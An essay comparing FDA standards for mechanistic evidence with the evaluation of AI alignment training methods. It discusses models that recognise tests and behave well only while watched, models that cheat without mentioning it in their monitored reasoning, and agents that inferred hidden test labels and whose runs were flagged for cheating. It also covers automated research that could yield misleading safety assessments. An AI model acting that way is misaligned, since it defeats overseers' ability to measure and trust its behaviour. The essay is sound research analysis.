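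Mechanism carries more weight once the FDA has approved a first version of a therapy. Many gene editors have a replaceable guide that directs them to a particular DNA sequence, so a company can target different mutations with versions that are otherwise almost identical. Under the February draft, the company could add a version for a mutation that nobody in the trial had. It would need laboratory data showing that the new version edits the right site, along with a safety assessment of edits elsewhere.

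The FDA developed this idea in another draft on 27 October 2026. As Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains, a company would define in advance how much the versions may differ and what laboratory results each must achieve. In most cases, it could then add versions within those limits without new clinical studies, but only where the relationship between the laboratory results and the effects in patients is well understood and predictable. If it isn't for a particular version, the FDA expects clinical data. BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* names some products that might benefit, including Beam Therapeutics' treatment for the metabolic disease phenylketonuria, which can result from many mutations in one gene.

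The February guidance still seems to be a draft. The comment period closed on 27 April 2026, the FDA still listed it as a draft in June, and coverage of the October proposal mentions no final version.

### Criticism of the framework

In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch, Steven Joffe and colleagues support using the framework for variants that affect one or a few people, but worry that it will be applied too broadly. They note that the 2025 article described the pathway as also open to common diseases with unmet need, and that a senior FDA official later said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. They want the final guidance to reduce the risk that such extensions inappropriately lower the FDA's standards. They also object that the agency announced the policy in a journal article, contrary to its own rules on guidance.

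The concern about common diseases seems well founded. The argument for accepting a weaker comparison is that a better one is impossible, but a company can usually run a randomised trial for a common disease.

Others think the framework may be too demanding. SCGE (2026), a consortium of genome-editing researchers, complains that the FDA does not make clear what counts as a "well-characterized" natural history, which is difficult to establish when a disease has only a few known patients. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, some groups want assurance that therapies that slow a disease will qualify, not only those with dramatic effects. The draft does accept slower progression as a benefit, but showing it requires knowing how fast the disease would have progressed without treatment, and for the rarest diseases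 nobody may know this.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The FDA insists on clinical outcomes because a drug that demonstrably acts on the known cause of a disease still may not help patients. The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start early in the heart's lower chambers. People who have a lot of these are more likely to die suddenly, when the chambers go into a fast or chaotic rhythm and stop pumping blood. Some drugs suppress the extra beats by blocking sodium channels, the pores through which heart muscle cells conduct electrical signals. The case for giving these drugs to heart attack survivors was roughly as follows:

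1. The drug blocks sodium channels in the heart.
2. Blocking them suppresses the extra beats.
3. With fewer extra beats, fatal rhythms start less often.
4. Fewer patients die suddenly.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the FDA approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a dangerous fast rhythm. By then, safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. CAST tested whether suppressing the extra beats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* lists the trial's arms as flecainide, encainide, moricizine and a placebo.

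The investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. They first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, they had succeeded in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. They then randomly assigned only these patients, who had already shown the effect that was supposed to protect them, to continue with an effective drug or take a placebo.

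In April 1989, after patients had been in the trial for an average of 10 months, the investigators stopped the part that tested encainide and flecainide, because more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the final counts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
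|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on the placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die from an abnormal rhythm as those on the placebo, and 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause. Those ratios match the 1989 interim analysis, but the final counts give about 2.6 and 2.4.

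The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST II, which also ended early. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients who took moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

The drugs had blocked the channels and suppressed the extra beats, as expected. The third link, from fewer extra beats to fewer fatal rhythms, failed. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not have helped much. That alone would have left death rates about equal, so the drugs must also have done harm in a way the explanation left out. The usual suggestion is that they slow electrical signals in damaged muscle, so that a signal can travel in a circle and keep re-exciting the heart. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that arrhythmias and interruptions of the heart's blood supply were about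 equally common in both groups but killed more often in the treated one. This suggests that the drugs made such events harder to survive.

No further work on the first two links would have revealed this. Doctors would probably have missed it in ordinary practice too. A doctor who gave one of the drugs to 20 such patients would have seen their extra beats disappear, and could have expected one or two deaths in 10 months instead of about one. Few people would notice that difference without a control group.

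Doctors may also have applied the trial's result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended it from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that the drug harms those patients. A finding that a treatment is dangerous also holds only under certain conditions.

### What carries over to alignment training

Some features of drug regulation have close parallels in AI, though philosophers of medicine disagree about how much mechanistic evidence should count in general. A failure like the one in CAST is easy to imagine in AI training. Suppose a developer notices that models which cheat on tasks often mention cheating in their written reasoning, and trains a model until it stops mentioning it. Monitoring the reasoning would show that the mentions had disappeared. But if the mentions were only a sign of the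 tendency to cheat, the model may now cheat without writing about it, so someone would have to check whether it still cheats.

The FDA's doubts about diseases with several causes also seem relevant. In the flattery example, a user's opinion might influence the model's answer by several routes. Evidence that training had blocked one route would resemble evidence that a drug acts on one cause among many. A single fault that explains the whole problem, like the missing enzyme in mucopolysaccharidosis, is probably uncommon in a large network.

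Developers will also want to reuse a method on new models without repeating every test, much as a gene therapy company wants to add new versions. They could sensibly adopt the condition in the October draft and rely on a quick measurement of a new model only if they understood how that measurement relates to behaviour in use and had reason to think the relationship still held. Similarly, the FDA is likely to accept an animal model as confirmatory evidence only if earlier drugs have had the same effect in the animals as in people. A developer who tests a method on small or deliberately flawed models could ask whether results on such models have predicted results on full-sized ones before.

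### Where drugs and trained models differ

When the FDA judges a mechanism, much of the relevant biology comes from people who have no stake in the drug. Scientists at many institutions study the same diseases, often for decades, and can correct each other. The company that makes laronidase didn't have to discover what the missing enzyme does. But the developer of a new AI model may be the only organisation with full access to it, and an automated researcher may have written both the method and the explanation. Human enzymes also stay the same from one drug to the next, while developers may replace a model within months.

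Target engagement is harder to define for a model. A gene editor targets a known sequence, and a laboratory can count how many copies it changed. The influence of a user's opinion on a model's answers has no agreed location in the network and no standard test. Anthropic's tool for translating internal activity into phrases might help, but someone would first have to establish how accurate the phrases are. Developers have better access than doctors, but they have trouble interpreting what they find. They can read every number in the network as often as they like without harming it, while KJ's doctors could not safely take one sample of his liver.

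AI developers can also make a better comparison than is possible in medicine, because they can keep a copy of the model from before the training and give both versions the same inputs. No patient can be both treated and untreated, so medicine needs control groups and natural histories. Comparing the two versions of the model shows what that training run changed, though other runs of the same method might turn out differently.

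The most important difference, however, is that a model may be able to recognise a test and behave well only until it ends, which a patient's body cannot do. Patients do respond to being in a trial. They may feel better because they expect to, or take their pills more regularly. Investigators deal with much of this by giving the control group a placebo and not telling anyone who received which. But expecting to recover does not replace a missing enzyme, and the patients in CAST could not delay a fatal arrhythmia until the trial was over. With a model, comparison with an untrained copy doesn't solve the problem, because both may recognise the test.

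Drug regulators can accept unknown mechanisms because a good trial will usually show whether a drug helps. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) corrected a mistaken explanation because deaths are easy to count and survival cannot be faked. If a model can behave differently when tested, its developers need an account of the mechanism more than drug companies do, but they are also less able to tell from the results that the account is wrong.

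## Whether a known mechanism reduces the need to test the models

The case for asking how a training method works, as well as how its models score, rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A mechanism account gives reasons to expect the method to work that don't depend on how the new model behaves.
2. People can check those reasons.
3. The check goes wrong in different cases from the tests, so it can catch some bad methods that pass them.
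4. The account covers situations that nobody can test.

If these premises hold, a developer with a well-checked account of the mechanism needs less evidence from tests to reach the same confidence, but that doesn't mean the developer could stop testing. The premises hold more fully for some accounts than for others, so some accounts could replace more testing.

### Why test results need an argument too

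It might seem simpler to let an AI system search for training methods and judge them purely by results. *Automation collapse*, a 2024 post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this saves less work than it appears to. The post distinguishes three levels of automation:

1. People write the overall method for making a model safe, and AI systems fill in the details. People are confident that those details won't make the method unsafe.
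2. An AI system searches for the method itself. People judge what it finds by looking at test results for the models that the method produces.
3. An AI system searches for the method and may also invent new experiments. People look at the results, but they also read the AI's explanations and check the method directly.

(At a fourth level, people would simply trust the AI to know when it is right. The post leaves this aside, because it would take more capable systems than plans for automated alignment research normally start with.)

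The post's main claim is that level 2 amounts to level 1. To judge methods purely by results, people have to set up an AI researcher, an environment in which it can train models and collect data, and experiments to test what it produces. This setup takes in data and outputs a supposedly safe model, so it is itself a training method that people designed. If they would want a safety case for a colleague's method, they should want one for this setup too. That safety case would have to show that the experiments would catch any unsafe model or method the AI researcher produced.

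Such a safety case would have to address problems that researchers already know from human-written methods. Human judges may make systematic errors that a model can exploit. A model may detect a flaw in an argument without being able to show people where it is. A long series of steps may be unsafe even though each step looks safe. Anyone who argues that the AI researcher won't search hard enough to find the weaknesses in the tests would have to show how much searching the tests can withstand.

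Judging AI-written methods by their results could still be a good plan, and it might speed up research a great deal. But the post suggests that a good argument for this plan may also support a simpler one. For example, if the safety case relies on the AI researcher's ability to build honeypots that expose misaligned models, people could perhaps train one model to find situations in which another misbehaves, without using the more autonomous AI researcher. A narrower system is easier to analyse and contain, and may work with weaker models.

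A commenter on the post makes the point more generally. People can check whether a process for making models is safe by studying its specification or by running it and examining the outputs. Studying the specification requires an argument that this kind of process is safe, and examining the outputs also requires an argument that those outputs, from that process, would show safety. The flattery benchmark, for example, is informative only if there is some reason to think that behaviour on it carries over to ordinary conversation.

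People who check the method directly avoid the collapse because they no longer rely only on experiments they had to justify in advance. But they then have to assess the AI's scientific reasoning, which may be much harder than reading scores.

### Where the reasons come from

Some reasons in a mechanism account don't depend on any model's behaviour. In the flattery example, anyone can confirm from the training data that copying the user earns only about 50%.

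The claim that training will then weaken the influence of the user's opinion is harder to justify. It relies on general knowledge of how training changes networks, which researchers gained by training earlier models and seeing what they did. One could object that the account therefore still depends on the outputs of models.

Evidence for the mechanism also depends on testing earlier models, but researchers could test those more safely. They can give a small model a known flaw, let it misbehave, and train hundreds of copies to see how often the flaw survives. A small or old model is also less likely to recognise a test. Similarly, medical researchers study one population to learn about another because they can study the first more conclusively, as the philosopher Jon Williamson points out in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019). The developer still has to show that the new model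 resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. And this argument fails if researchers judged the earlier models only by the same kind of benchmark they now distrust.

### A dispute in the philosophy of medicine

Philosophers of medicine have debated whether scientists need evidence of mechanism to establish that one thing causes another. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, claimed that they normally do. According to this claim, known as the Russo-Williamson thesis, scientists have to show both that the two things are correlated, after allowing for other factors, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. They need both because a correlation may have other explanations, such as chance, bias, or a third factor that affects both things.

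Williamson gives examples from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Two large studies found a correlation between heavy mobile phone use and certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak. IARC considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it didn't rule out a causal link. In 2002, IARC had only limited evidence that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, itself caused cancer in people. Some years later, IARC accepted that the acid causes cancer because the evidence of mechanism had become strong, even though there was little new evidence from people.

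Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, replies that good trials are often enough by themselves. People used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. Insisting on a mechanism can also lead to deaths. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found evidence that antiseptic procedures would reduce deadly fevers among new mothers. Doctors rejected his findings, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain them.

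Williamson answers that the thesis only requires scientists to establish that a mechanism exists, which they can do without knowing its details. If enough good trials agree, and researchers can rule out bias, chance and other explanations, some mechanism must be producing the effect. He adds that trials very rarely meet these conditions. Howick, who had already heard a version of this reply from Williamson in correspondence, thinks it would be circular to infer a mechanism from a trial's result and then count the mechanism as further support for that result.

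This debate gives less support to mechanism accounts of training methods than one might expect. A developer who compares the same model before and after fine-tuning already has good evidence that the training changed the score, so some mechanism must exist. It could be account A (the user's opinion loses its influence everywhere) or account B (it loses its influence only in the training format). The Russo-Williamson thesis gives no reason to find out which, and the main reason to do so is that the two lead to different behaviour outside the tests.

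Howick's point about circularity also applies to any account that an automated researcher works out from the scores alone. Such an account can't make a developer less dependent on the scores, because there is no other evidence for it.

### How much people can check

Howick worries mainly that people often reason badly from mechanisms. They seldom identify every mechanism that a treatment affects. He reproduces part of a chart of metabolism that comes with 49 explanatory notes, and according to at least one of them, the order of two steps is unknown. Even when scientists know the mechanisms, they may be unable to predict how a treatment will affect them. Researchers have listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition that doctors prescribe them for. In the arrhythmia trial, the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as expected, but more patients died.

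Howick would accept such reasoning where scientists have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, know how they behave under treatment, and have allowed for their complexity and for the role of chance. His example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. There is strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Howick thinks this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe, and he questions whether it was ethical to run the trial that later confirmed it. But the evidence that radiotherapy doesn't cause severe side effects still came from clinical studies.

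The explanation is convincing because it is short and there is good evidence for each step. Parts of an explanation of alignment training can be equally short and well supported. Suppose a programming task has a bug that gives full marks to an empty answer. If a developer fixes the bug, training on that task can no longer reward empty answers. The claim that the model will also stop exploiting other bugs involves many more steps, and nobody can check it by reading the task's code. So a good explanation might almost entirely replace some tests while barely reducing the need for others.

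When an AI system writes the account, people may also have to check unfamiliar science. An AI will probably have to be quite capable to invent new kinds of experiment or explain why subtle alignment failures won't occur, and people may struggle to assess its work. *Automation collapse* recommends deciding in advance what standard of evidence to apply and who will do the checking.

Some of the evidence may also make a method look worse than it is. Suppose a model is mostly aligned, but a few unusual phrasings can trick it into misbehaving. An AI doing the research could paraphrase a harmless request many times until one version made the model misbehave, then present that version as one that might plausibly come up in ordinary use. To see that this is poor evidence of misalignment, an assessor would need to know how the AI found the phrasing and how likely a real user would be to write it.

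In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they don't intend to sabotage alignment research, because much of this research is hard to supervise. A second AI that reviews the work might make the same errors.

The commenter on *Automation collapse* also argues that if people accept an AI's explanation, someone still has to say why their acceptance is good evidence that the explanation is right, especially if it is unlike anything they have assessed before. This seems correct, so checking the method directly needs a justification too. But it gives people a second kind of evidence, which is worth more if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the tests.

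### When the tests and the check fail together

Howick allows that evidence from trials and evidence from mechanisms may have different pitfalls, so a claim supported by both is less likely to be false. He considers this point much weaker than the Russo-Williamson thesis. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains the reasoning for experiments in general. If two experiments with unrelated sources of error give the same result, it is unlikely that both went wrong and still agreed.

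But the errors may be related. Doctors once prescribed hormone replacement therapy (HRT) widely, partly because studies suggested that women who took it were less likely to die of heart disease. The mechanism was also plausible, since oestrogen seemed to lower blood lipids, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting. But in 2002, a randomised trial suggested that HRT made women more likely to die of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer. One clue that something was wrong with the earlier studies was that women who didn't take HRT were also more likely to die by homicide. HRT can hardly prevent that, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. The studies and the mechanism had agreed, yet both seem to have been misleading, at least for women over 60. Some researchers think HRT may still protect women in their fifties.

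A calculation shows how much it matters whether the errors are related. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose the prior probability that a proposed method works is 0.3. If it works, it passes the tests with probability 0.95, and if it doesn't, it passes with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it works, given a pass, is

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40

Now someone checks the mechanism account. Suppose that if the method works, the account survives the check with probability 0.6. This is well below 1 because a method can work for some reason other than the one its author gives. The value of the check then depends on how often an account survives when the method has passed the tests but doesn't work:

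| Type of check | Account survives if the method doesn't work | Probability that the method works, if the account survives | Probability that the method works, if the account fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has different blind spots from the tests | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Shares the tests' blind spot | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

If the account passes a check that has different blind spots from the tests, that is worth about as much as passing four more independent tests of the original kind. A check that shares the tests' blind spot adds very little, though it may look just as thorough. For example, asking the model new questions in the training format would not distinguish account A from account B. It would be more informative to look inside the network and see whether the user's opinion still affects the answer when the format changes.

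Trying several accounts can weaken even a good check. Suppose an automated researcher writes five accounts of the same method and submits one that survives the check. If the method doesn't work and each account has an independent 0.1 chance of surviving, the probability that at least one survives is 0.41. If the method works, that probability is 0.99. A surviving account then implies a probability of about 0.62 that the method works, compared with 0.80 if the researcher had written only one account. An assessor therefore needs to know how many accounts the researcher tried.

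In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. Developers could estimate how often a check accepts a false account the same way they calibrate tests, by planting a known flaw. For instance, they could train a model to ignore opinions in only one question format and see whether the check still accepts account A. As with test calibration, the estimate may not hold for the next model.

### Reaching situations that nobody has tested

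An account of a mechanism can support predictions about an untested situation only if the same mechanism operates there. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a difficulty with showing this, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. Scientists who test a chemical on rats to learn what it does to people have to show that rats and people are alike in the ways that matter for this chemical. But if they already knew enough about its effects on people to show that, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

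Steel answers that scientists can work with partial knowledge of people. They first work out the mechanism in rats, step by step, and then compare only the stages at which rats and people are most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. He calls this comparative process tracing. Sometimes comparing one late stage is enough, if any important difference at an earlier stage would have to show up there.

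Trott, who is interested in research on language models, describes the main example from Steel's book in a review, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. People with more exposure to aflatoxins get more cancer, but this could have another cause, and a trial that exposed people to them would be unethical. All three species begin to break down the toxin in a similar way. Mice then detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and people do not. In rat liver cells, the product binds to DNA, and the cells have unusually many mutations of a particular kind. Human cells in the laboratory show the same kind of mutation. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide to people than mice are.

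Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel's approach doesn't escape the circle. Steel needs human studies to show that people resemble rats, and they say those studies make the rat studies redundant. This seems too strong because, as they note, one of the human studies used blood samples and did not measure clinical outcomes. The human samples provide evidence about how people process the toxin, and the rat studies provide evidence about what happens to an animal that processes it that way.

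Howick and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out that researchers may miss a mechanism. In a 2006 trial, six volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in people as in the monkeys used for safety tests. The volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused no observed harm in the monkeys, but they had a catastrophic immune reaction. One possible explanation, given in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, is that the type of cell that drove the reaction has CD28 receptors in people but not in monkeys. In that case, people had the mechanism that researchers had studied in monkeys, but also another that the monkeys lacked.

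Animal tests can also make a useful drug look ineffective. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it largely gave up. Akira Endo, whose team had isolated the drug, kept studying it and found that rat livers compensate by producing more of the enzyme it inhibits. This suggested it might work in species that don't compensate the same way, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys.

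### From a small model to a larger one

Developers face a similar problem when they want to move a training method from a small model to a larger one. Suppose they have studied the flattery method closely in a small model and established that account A is true there. If they followed Steel, they would look for the links in the account where the two models are most likely to differ, rather than repeat all this work on the larger model.

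The training signal should be similar, because the data are the same. It depends on the model already knowing most of the answers, but developers can check this before training by asking the larger model the questions without a user's opinion. The internal change is more likely to differ, so developers should concentrate on inspecting it. A larger model may find it easier to recognise the question format, which would make account B more plausible. The user's opinion may also influence its answer in more ways. If all of this influence passes through one part of the network, developers could compare just that part, but they would have to show that nothing bypasses it.

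The larger model may also have abilities that the small one lacks, such as recognising a test. Developers wouldn't discover these by comparing the stages they found in the small model, just as researchers didn't discover the danger of TGN1412 by comparing receptors. Developers also have to ask what else the larger model can do, and whether any of it could change the result.

Unlike toxicologists, developers can experiment directly on the system they want to know about. They can train the larger model, examine it, and delete it if something is wrong. A small model can still be useful, because developers may have no good reason to trust how the larger model behaves in tests, even with complete access to it. In the small model, they can learn how a particular internal change affects behaviour, with less risk that the model recognises the tests. They can then look for the same change in the larger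 one. Howick and colleagues' claim that the rats are redundant may therefore not apply to the small model. If a method fails on a small model, developers should find out why before they abandon it, as the story of compactin suggests. The flattery method, for example, might fail because the small model knows too few of the answers.

Finally, an explanation that is true when developers release a model may not stay true. Trott describes Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village, which let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, even villagers who relied on wage labour benefited. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, and they soon found it better to rent machines than hire labourers. An explanation of how irrigation helped poor villagers could have been correct at the start and wrong a few years later.

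People who use a less flattering model might adapt too. If it stops deferring to their opinions, some may start to phrase them as instructions, such as "assume this is true", and account A doesn't cover instructions. Developers might not think to test for this before release, but someone who knew how the method worked would have a better idea of what to look for in records of real use.

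## What automated researchers have supplied with their methods

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents invented training methods, ran them and tried to improve the methods' scores. The agents gave reasons for many of their methods, but the researchers chose between methods by score and rarely tested whether the reasons were right.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

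People may eventually have to train AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this problem with two models. A weak model labels the training data, and a stronger one learns from those labels, many of which are wrong. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described giving this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. In the main task, a model had to say which of two chat responses was better. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

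PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction and shared its findings and code with the others.

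The researchers didn't give the agents the correct labels for the test questions, but let them submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. An agent could keep whatever happened to score well, including a lucky random seed, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on fresh questions of the same kind. Some agents also worked out a few of the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

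For a stricter test, the researchers tried two of the methods on new tasks, where the model had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding.

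Wen and colleagues explain that this weaker method relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which are much worse for code than for maths. They had already measured this gap when they set up their baselines, so someone who knew what the method relied on could have expected trouble with code before running the method.

### What the agents' reasons looked like

The study describes five of the methods, with a paragraph and some annotated pseudocode for each. Their PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.93, so the five don't include any method listed at 0.97.

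The annotations often include a reason. One method, Overlap Density, selects the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representations of them. Among other things, it prefers examples whose neighbours in that representation have the same label, and examples about which the weak teacher is moderately uncertain. According to the annotation, too much confidence from the teacher suggests a shortcut, and too little suggests noise. This is plausible, but the study reports no test of it.

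The agents usually ran ablations, removing parts of a method to see whether the score fell. An ablation can show that a part helps, but not that it helps for the stated reason. For example, removing the preference for moderate uncertainty might lower the score even if shortcuts had nothing to do with the drop.

Wen and colleagues call Overlap Density "alien", though they found most of the ideas simple and intuitive. They say people can still understand all of them, and that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect this to change if researchers reward agents only for results. They suggest training the agents to make their work legible.

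They also doubt that an elegant idea is more likely to work. For example, they say estimating the probability that each label is correct may sound elegant but do worse than simply training a model on its own outputs. If so, a convincing rationale is a poor way to predict a method's score.

### Correcting the teacher's labels

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, does estimate the probability that each label is correct. It reached a PGR of 0.78. ("EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating unknown quantities and refitting a model to them.) It works roughly like this:

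1. Before any training, the strong model chooses between responses A and B. The method records how much more probable it finds one answer than the other, using several prompts and both orders of the responses.
2. The method estimates how often the weak teacher makes mistakes. This estimate can vary from one example to the next, depending on such things as the teacher's confidence and whether the two models agree.
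3. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference, which gives a corrected probability for each label.
4. The strong model trains on these probabilities. The method then uses the trained model's predictions to estimate the teacher's mistakes again and correct the labels again, and repeats this once more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher is right 70% of the time, whichever response is better, and says A. If the strong model gives A a probability of *s*, the corrected probability of A is

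0.7*s* ÷ (0.7*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*))

| Strong model's probability for A | Corrected probability of A | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | Flips to B |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | Could be either |
| 0.45 | 0.66 | Stays A, slightly less certain |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | No change |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Stays A, more certain |

The label flips only if the strong model gives B a probability above 0.7, the teacher's accuracy. If the strong model has only mild preferences, almost all the labels stay the same, including the wrong ones. The method therefore requires a strong model with clear preferences on the data.

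Mild preferences also make it harder to estimate how often the teacher is wrong. The method has no labels known to be correct, so it must infer the teacher's accuracy from how the teacher's labels relate to the strong model's preferences. If the strong model gave every response a probability of 0.5, a teacher who was right 70% of the time could look exactly like one who was guessing.

The strong model's clear preferences also have to be right more than half the time. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that this kind of training can fail when the strong model becomes confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots. Suppose that on some topic the strong model gives A a probability of 0.2, but its preferences there are unrelated to which response is better. The teacher's label is still right 70% of the time, and flipping it makes it right only 30% of the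 time.

### Why the method didn't help in production

Wen and colleagues tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset about which chat responses are more helpful. The best version they found raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary says that the production test used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The study itself names EM Posterior, so the test tells us less about the method that reached 0.97.)

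They attribute the failure to an unmet scope condition, that the model must have clear preferences. On the production data, the model's preferences between A and B were too weak to correct the labels meaningfully. This corresponds to the rows near 0.5 in the table.

They gave this explanation after seeing the result, and they are unsure why the preferences were weak. They suspect that they didn't elicit them well, because they asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but they didn't try this. So nobody has shown that the method works on this data once the preferences are clear enough. The method may have scored well originally for some other reason, perhaps because it suited that particular dataset. Wen and colleagues themselves say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on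 which the agents found them.

A developer could easily have checked the condition beforehand, because the preferences come from the model before training and collecting them requires no correct labels. The developer could have run the model on a sample of the production data and counted how often its preference was strong enough to overturn the teacher's label. If this happened for only 1% of examples, the developer would have had little reason to expect a large improvement. With a few hundred correct labels, the developer could also have checked whether the strong preferences were usually right.

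According to an annotation in the pseudocode, the method falls back on the strong model's preference if the teacher is unreliable. The annotation doesn't cover the opposite case, in which the strong model has no clear preference. An explanation of the mechanism that included this condition would have given the researchers something specific to measure before they spent time on production training.

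### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), required a written explanation before each method ran. It covered ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

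For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. They knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the questions. They couldn't train the small model on answers from a more capable one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

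A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its total is zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

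According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of the behavioural audits, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

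Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had no more than eight hours per idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

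A monitor that read the agents' records afterwards flagged 2.4% of the runs for cheating. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from those runs.

### The mini-papers

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, each with what Chen and colleagues call a mini-paper. Each mini-paper had to describe the training objective, data and settings, cite at least five earlier works, and explain why the failure occurs and why the method should fix it. The agent wrote it before training, so it contained no results. The system then froze the text so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the score, which is an advantage over explanations like the one for the production result.

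Chen and colleagues publish an abridged example for sycophancy. A model answers a question, and the user replies with something like "Are you sure?" and suggests a different answer. The same model then writes two continuations, one that keeps to its first answer and one that gives in. The method uses preference optimisation to favour the first continuation, by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(keep) ÷ π₀(keep)) − log(π(give in) ÷ π₀(give in))])

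Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to keep to the answer, and less likely to give in, than it was before training.

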